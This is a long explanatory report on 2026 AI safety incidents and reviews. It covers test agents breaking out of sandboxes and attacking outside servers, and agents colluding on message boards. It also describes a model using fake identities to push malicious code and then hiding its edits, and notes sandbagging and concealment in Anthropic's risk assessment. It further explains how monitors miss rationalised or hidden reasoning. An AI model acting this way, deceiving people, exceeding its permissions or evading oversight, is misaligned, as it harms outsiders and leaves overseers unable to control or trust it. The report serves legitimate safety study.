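An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. When a task was impossible by approved means, a large reasoning budget gave the agent plenty of time to look for other ways to succeed.

The exact number of impossible tasks is unknown, but the benchmark's creators estimate 30–40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. That is more than the 198 tasks without a correct answer. One possible explanation for the difference is that models had already found unintended ways to answer some of the impossible tasks, since OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

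The third pattern was unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this habit to situations where the tool was unavailable. The more serious forms, such as sharing data between agents that were meant to be separate, became much more common during training. The model behind the attack had trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. Besides closing a security hole, stopping both in May might have helped by giving the model less practice at using them. AISI has also reported unauthorised actions by agents in its own cyber tests.

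Agents adopted goals from one another. One recognised that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents damaged their own chances in the test to run risky experiments for the group. Others refused to take part in the attack, but there were too few of them to stop it.

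### Would the product safeguards have stopped them?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the dangerous behaviour. After the incident, it tested several of them on ExploitGym or on records of the attack. For three of the four, the case for switching them off during the test is weak:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's result afterwards | Could it have run during the test? |
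|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers | Not without disrupting the test |
| Product instructions and software | Could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold | Probably, though it might have changed the scores |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested | Probably |
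| Monitoring of reasoning, in its improved form | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Yes |

The result for the classifiers is the least informative. ExploitGym's tasks require models to attack software, so a classifier that blocks cyberattacks should flag much of the test even when the agents follow the rules, which gave OpenAI a sound reason to turn the classifiers off. But a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't prevent the agent from showing what it can do. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in tests of this kind, which shows that monitoring is compatible with measuring an agent's abilities.

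OpenAI had intended isolation to make up for the missing safeguards, so the test depended heavily on the sandbox. The company already knew then that agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. A public product usually has more protection because the company expects harm from customer misuse. In a capability test, the developer removes protection from a model that may be stronger than anything it sells, so the remaining controls have to be better than those around a product.

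It is unclear whether the 100-fold reduction would have prevented the attack. If it had held for every agent, about seven would have taken part instead of 700. Seven might have been too few to organise anything, but they might also have been enough, since a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. The test's instructions had already limited agents to the intended flaw, and many worked hard to get round this.

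OpenAI also had the benefit of hindsight when it reported that its monitor of agents' reasoning would have caught the incident, because it had first improved the monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour involved. A fair test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the developers had not seen. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert, found the right test and let it continue.

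The evidence supports OpenAI's narrower point that customers using its public products face a much lower risk of this behaviour, but that doesn't excuse the lack of monitoring in the test.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment involved and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the internal model. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had made some of its promised changes by then, while others were unfinished:

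| Area | In place by 26 August | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Extra controls between high-risk work and the internet | Stronger sandboxes and continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences |
| Monitoring | Required for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Coverage of all work in which models use tools |
| Response | Automatic alerts and a 30-minute limit for resolving the most serious ones | Automatic shutdown, and clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run |
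| Alignment | More use of graders that check how an agent completed a task | Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task |

OpenAI also wants to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the cause most directly, because in July an agent with an impossible task had little to gain by giving up. But it is harder to verify than a network block, and OpenAI has not yet shown that agents trained this way will stop when they have a large budget and hundreds of other agents are urging them to continue.

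On 20 September an agent in training reached the internet again, which was an early test of the new system. Monitoring caught the breach within minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken more than a week to discover the intrusion at Hugging Face. But staff were again slow to stop the work, so human response was still the weak point.

Outsiders have had to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident while the investigation continued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

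OpenAI published a technical report, as it had promised, and gave METR unusually broad access. But Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, which would help others repeat the test. Covino and colleagues judge that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so those laws might not require a company to report a similar incident in the future.

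## Unauthorised actions by agents in the British institute's own tests

From 25 to 28 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this on 4 August. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were its normal practice in such tests.

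AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of them an agent went beyond its task on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
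| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine runs for Mythos 5. That is 21% of its runs, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to overstepping and every run were independent, a gap this large in Sol's favour would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what others had left online. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical agent would do this.

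### The attack that a maintainer stopped

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers develop and share code. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target through software the target uses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

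The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The people who stopped the attack were not part of the test and had not agreed to serve as its last safeguard.

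One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. This resembles the message boards at OpenAI, on a much smaller scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. According to OpenAI, as reported by CyberScoop, the model tried to recover accounts with another agent's credentials and accessed a server prepared for exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI says the set-up did not work. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, notes that neither action seems to have involved deceiving people.

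### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was a much quicker response than OpenAI's on 19 July.

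AISI's agents had been taking unauthorised actions since 25 July, and AISI had no monitor on the test itself. The alert was also partly luck, since an agent that had used only ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI traces the behaviour to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

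### Measuring a dangerous ability safely

As in OpenAI's test, the classifiers had to be off for AISI to measure what the models could do. AISI also wanted realistic conditions, which include internet access because real attackers have it. A more realistic test therefore leaves people outside the test less protected.

The agents did not need fully open internet access. AISI had provided it mainly so that they could download tools, which does not require creating accounts or writing to strangers. But restricting access is difficult, as OpenAI found when its agents got online through Artifactory.

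Another solution is to simulate the internet as well. AISI did this in its follow-up experiments, which put nobody outside at risk. However, a model may notice that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes it hard to know how it would behave on a real network.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

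Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The remedy depends on whether the agent was sincerely mistaken and needed better information, or ignored good information and needed different training. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) returned to the original run to find out which it was.

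Agents on long tasks work partly from automatic summaries of what they have done. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and corrected wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some trials they let the model continue the task with simulated tools, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

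With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it prepared or attempted the attack in all 25 trials. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of the 25.

Facts about the victim had no visible effect on the model's behaviour, but a plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks. AISI had given no such prohibition in July, and it would probably have helped. The prohibition still failed in three of 25 cases, which makes it far too weak to rely on.

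Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also reasoned that the target could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never target one. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helps to finish tasks, but they could not check this because they had no details of Anthropic's training.

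They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, with the cyber classifiers off:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
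| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Each scenario began after several failed attempts at the task, when a persistent agent is most likely to overstep, so the 60% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A low score is not always reassuring either. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition might attempt it.

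The newer Claude models appear to behave much better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs.

Models also sometimes make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation. OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

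Motivated reasoning also weakens monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents that summer because the model had rationalised its actions. AISI's alert in July came from network traffic, so it did not depend on how the model described its actions.

### Other incidents that summer

On 30 July, five days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of 481 million transcripts.

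The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Their actions were therefore more excusable than those of the agents at AISI, although they did more damage. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library and compromised a security company.

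In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, objected to grouping these cases together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. He said that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the cases.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought that talk of agents "going rogue" obscured human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried about the models, because similar behaviour had appeared at several companies with strong reasons to prevent it. AISI's later experiments partly support Hobbhahn. Rates of unauthorised actions ranged from 0% to 60% across models given the same kind of hacking task, so the task alone does not explain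 the behaviour.

Reports about OpenAI's agents also fit Mitchell's explanation poorly, because the agents' task apparently had nothing to do with hacking. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of activity between March and September. The agents seem to have been looking up statistics, including Australian prescription figures, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get round the limits of their sandbox.

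The agents reached unreleased versions of several websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. As far as Majid and colleagues know, the data the agents obtained there was already public. The agents also looked for exposed files on a climate research site and tried to manipulate a US Department of Education database, but the investigators did not establish that either attempt succeeded. Because some records are missing, the investigators could not rule out that the agents accessed sensitive data.

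The evidence for these cases varies in strength:

| Case | What is established | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 19 unauthorised actions, no known harm | AISI; Anthropic and OpenAI for their own models; GitHub for breaches of its terms |
| Anthropic's tests | Unauthorised access in four incidents | Anthropic |
| Meta's test | A model exploited a flaw at another company | Meta |
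| Agents on Australian and other public sites | Access to unreleased sites, unsuccessful or unverified attempts elsewhere | Majid and colleagues, from public records only |

Järviniemi and colleagues list a September notice from OpenAI about an incident on a wiki where one of the agents had asked for help with the Australian data. The notice makes the attribution to OpenAI more plausible but does not confirm what happened on the Australian site.

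### New rules for testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that, with support from the NCSC, the institute has tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. In August, AISI had said that staff would have to justify internet access each time and would check whether agents could solve each task by the intended route.

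AISI could then resume most of its testing. It describes the changes as a first phase and is still expanding its work on security, isolation and monitoring. It had also promised to search past tests for similar behaviour. METR is to review the incident independently, which matters because so far AISI has investigated its own test and Anthropic has investigated its own model.

Some security specialists want stricter isolation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at Accenture, told Alspach that testers should use computers with no physical connection to the internet. This would have prevented the attack on the maintainer, and AISI's simulations show that testers can study such behaviour offline. But the results would be less certain for models that notice they are in a simulation.

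The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, for organisations that test agents with access to tools or networks, or with reduced safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limiting permissions, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is consistent with the three trials in which Mythos 5 attacked despite a written prohibition.

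The guidance also advises testers to issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. That would help with a shared credential like the one OpenAI's agents misused in July, but it would not have been enough at AISI, where the agents opened their own GitHub accounts. The institute needed GitHub's help to clear up what they had left.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing their models. AISI wants to agree good practice with developers and is not asking for binding rules. The Australian document does not cover agents in everyday use, where an organisation can't simply disconnect them from the people and systems they work with.

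## An outside review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's staff use its models for everyday research and engineering, so the company can't make the models safe just by cutting off their access to its systems. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low.

Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). On 20 October, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

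### The danger Anthropic assessed

Anthropic was concerned with a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. A model could sabotage particular safety research or deliberately do such research badly, which is called sandbagging. It could help a future misaligned model by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

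The assessment covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally, and is current as of 15 July 2026. The incident in AISI's cyber test began ten days later, and Anthropic had not yet examined the records when it published the report.

Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the company's arguments would still support that rating, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

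Mowshowitz thinks the list of eight is too narrow because it concentrates on deliberate sabotage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a good score, and much of the damage they did, including to OpenAI's own training, was a by-product. The objection is fair because Anthropic's conclusion holds only if the list leaves out nothing important.

### How the argument fits together

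Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some may be unknown but pervasive, which means that it would appear across a broad range of situations. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

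Anthropic does not give an exact number for the total risk, but argues that at least one factor is small for each kind of misalignment. Known misalignment certainly exists, but Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from it. Severe pervasive misalignment could do great harm, but Anthropic considers it very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment.

The evidence for these judgments concerns what the models can do, how they behave in tests and what monitoring would catch. METR's verdicts on the three differ a good deal:

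| Evidence | Anthropic's position | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low |
| Behaviour in tests | Severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence |
| Monitoring | Most catastrophic harm is likely to be prevented | Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests |

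### What the models can do

Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the oversight the company relies on. It found them poor at four relevant skills: working out a plan without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they could get away with it.

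The rest of the argument depends heavily on the claim that the model can't hide its misbehaviour. A clean record in tests and in the company's logs is good evidence that the model behaves well only if that claim is true. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

METR had some evidence of its own about the models' limits. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

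A model that struggles with long projects would probably also struggle to run a secret one for months without a slip. This is an inference, because METR tested ordinary work, not concealment. Tests of concealment have their own weakness, since a model that was very good at hiding its abilities could also hide its skill at concealment. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less so.

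### How they behave in tests

Anthropic has several reasons for thinking that its models are not severely misaligned. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be severely misaligned. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave also gave Anthropic some reason to think that ordinary training would not produce severe misalignment without anyone noticing. Finally, Mythos 5 and Model 2 went through an alignment assessment, which tested and investigated how they behave when they have a chance to do something wrong.

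Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the more serious criticism, because methods that would miss a higher risk can't show that the risk is low.

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-behaved model passes the assessment 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 2%:

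(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

But if a misaligned model would pass the assessment 80% of the time, a model that passes still has an 8.6% chance of being misaligned, and the developer has learned almost nothing.

A misaligned model might pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) had raised this in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it was METR's main disagreement with the company then. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that the effect would be largest for a dangerously misaligned model, which is the case that matters, because such a model has the most to gain from behaving well under observation.

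Training can also teach a model to pass alignment tests without making it behave well. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and published the result. According to Mowshowitz, this raises the same concern.

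### What monitoring would catch

Anthropic argues that even if a model were misaligned, it would probably be caught before it caused a catastrophe. The company's automated monitors search records of its models' work, mostly after the work is done. Other safeguards, including sandboxes, classifiers and human review of code, can stop an action as it happens.

The argument relies on repetition. A model would have to plan and attempt most kinds of sabotage many times, so the monitors don't need to catch every attempt. If they catch 20% of attempts, and a plan takes 20 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is:

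1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

This argument is persuasive for slow sabotage that people can undo once they find it. It is weaker for a plan that needs only two attempts, where the chance of catching at least one falls to 36%. It also fails if the attempts are not independent, for example because the model has found a place that nobody monitors. Sandbagging is harder still to catch, since a monitor may not be able to tell deliberately poor research from an honest failure. And if a model copies itself to computers outside the company, catching it the next day may be too late, which is why Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately.

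Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge the examples, but several public disclosures support their conclusion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's chemical and biological classifiers had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz also points to a disclosure that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

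He reasonably asks whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, given that it failed to notice Claude breaking into outside systems during Anthropic's own cyber tests. The company found those incidents only when it reviewed old records after the news from OpenAI. In its later, wider search, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to review them.

### Anthropic's response and the limits of the review

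Anthropic saw the review before publication and had the right to veto it or redact any part, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, but did not alter any conclusion. Allowing the criticism to be published doesn't mean Anthropic agreed with every point.

METR calls the review "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring system or test the models again for the review. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the company had overlooked something. Anthropic has now agreed to give some METR staff much closer access, so METR expects to do later reviews on different terms.

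METR had reached a similar conclusion in May, when it reviewed the part of the February report that covered automated research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field of research.

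### Why an argument from limited ability expires

A major advantage of safety arguments based on limited ability is that they don't require anyone to establish a model's goals, since the model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan anyway. But developers are spending enormous sums to remove the limits these arguments depend on.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it:

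0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan, and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, or fifty times as high. To offset this, the developer would have to make misalignment or safeguard failure fifty times less likely, and those are the two areas where METR found the evidence weak. The other factors may also get worse, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors.

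Anthropic's own ratings have drifted in this direction, although it has changed the name and definition of the risk along the way:

| Assessment | Most capable models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

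The 2025 rating comes from a pilot report on sabotage, which METR reviewed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Developers can't know in advance when an argument from limited ability will stop holding, so they have to keep measuring what their models can do, which is becoming difficult. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities in its June tests because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to show further progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

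Reviewers can disagree about whether a model has already crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on misalignment 97 days after the date Anthropic's assessment covered, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 might well have been safer than Mythos 5, but a finding that Mythos 5 was not capable enough to be dangerous could not show that.

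### Better results from Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's later models look better behaved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox so that a model could reach outside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

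The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement in the kind of behaviour that caused the summer's incidents, but it would not make a weak sandbox safe for large teams of agents. If 100 agents each faced one such scenario and chose independently, the chance that at least one would go outside the limits would be about 96%. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, which presents fewer such opportunities.

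The harder problem is that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% is an average over scenarios in which the model suspected a test and scenarios in which it did not, and only the second group resembles ordinary use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it suspected a test in 90% of them. If it never overstepped when suspicious, every violation came from the remaining 10%, and the rate among those was:

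3.1% ÷ 10% = 31%

That would be close to the 39% for Mythos 5, and most of the apparent improvement would come from the model recognising the test. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which case is right.

Testers can directly compare scenarios where the model writes that it suspects a test with scenarios where it doesn't. This helps, but the comparison is imperfect. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the ones with the most obvious temptations. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, and testers would then put that scenario in the wrong group.

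A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. If it thinks "this is a test of my honesty", it has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks "none of this is real", it may do more harm, as Mythos 5 apparently did in AISI's test. A test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

AISI's July incident raised the same question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in follow-up experiments because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this if the models recognise those too. Records of real work would be better evidence, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. But serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work,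 so investigators would need a great many records and a reliable way to search them.

### Google's training error

Much of what developers know about a model's suspicions and intentions comes from its written reasoning. In July, OpenAI's agents were often candid in this reasoning, but a model can act differently from what it writes, and a mistake at Google showed how easily training can increase that mismatch.

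Google described the mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Training reinforces whatever behavior avoids the penalty. A model penalized for writing about a shortcut can stop either taking shortcuts or writing about them, and the second may be much easier to learn. This can happen without anyone at Google intending it or the model planning to deceive anyone.

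Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement. Google knew this was misleading because it had another way to identify shortcuts. Without one, a developer could make its monitoring worse while believing it had made its model safer.

When a monitor finds a model writing about something it shouldn't do, developers may be tempted to train the model not to write such things. The alarms then stop, but possibly only because the model has learned not to mention them. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It can still penalise shortcuts that it finds in a model's actions.

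The result is also relevant to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, which relies partly on its models being bad at leaving things out of their reasoning. Google's model began to leave out more after a training error, so a developer can't assume that models will have to become much more capable before they overcome this limit. Anthropic's models have faced similar pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the August report discloses that Anthropic exposed their written reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

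Written reasoning is still worth monitoring, because a model that openly describes a dangerous plan gives people a chance to stop it. People learn much less about a model's safety when its reasoning contains no such plan. Developers therefore need to compare the reasoning with records that the model doesn't write, such as network traffic and changes to files, and repeat the comparison after each major round of training. AISI found in tests that monitoring was becoming more difficult (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

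## Why so little is known about how well safeguards work

METR had a detailed report to review when it judged that Anthropic's evidence on misalignment was thin. Outsiders have much less information about most safeguards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use a key challenge for policymakers. They found that attacks were succeeding less often than before but still at a high rate, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. It was also unclear how far companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments.

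More testing would help with some of the causes, but not with the most basic one.

### Catastrophes are too rare to count

The obvious way to measure a safeguard is to compare how often the harm happens with it and without it. Engineers can do this for seat belts because car crashes are common. But the Belfer Center's paper on AI-enabled terrorism treats the first major attack as still to come, so there are no major attacks to compare.

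A quiet period tells us very little either. Suppose that without safeguards the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, and that good safeguards halve it to 1%. The chance of three years without an attack is then:

With safeguards: 0.99³ ≈ 97.0%

Without safeguards: 0.98³ ≈ 94.1%

Three uneventful years are almost as likely without the safeguards as with them. An uneventful record would have to last nearly 300 years to be 20 times as likely with the safeguards as without them.

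Smaller incidents are more common and could supply more data, as near misses do in aviation. But developers can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's figure of 832 banned accounts, for example, excludes any misuse it missed.

### Tests without real attackers

Since researchers can't count catastrophes, they measure how often testers get past the safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt. A similar chart in Bengio and colleagues' report uses developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. These figures are weak evidence of how often a would-be poisoner with no experience of attacking models would get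 dangerous help.

For biological weapons, the published studies leave out the most important test, which is whether working safeguards stop the novices they are mainly meant to stop. Hong and colleagues gave novices models with the classifiers turned off, and AISI had experts attack models with the safeguards on. Testing novices against working safeguards would be difficult because classifiers look for dangerous content, so they may not block the harmless stand-in tasks that make a trial safe.

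### Layers tested separately

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. GovAI, which researches AI governance, says current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, including access controls and monitoring after release.

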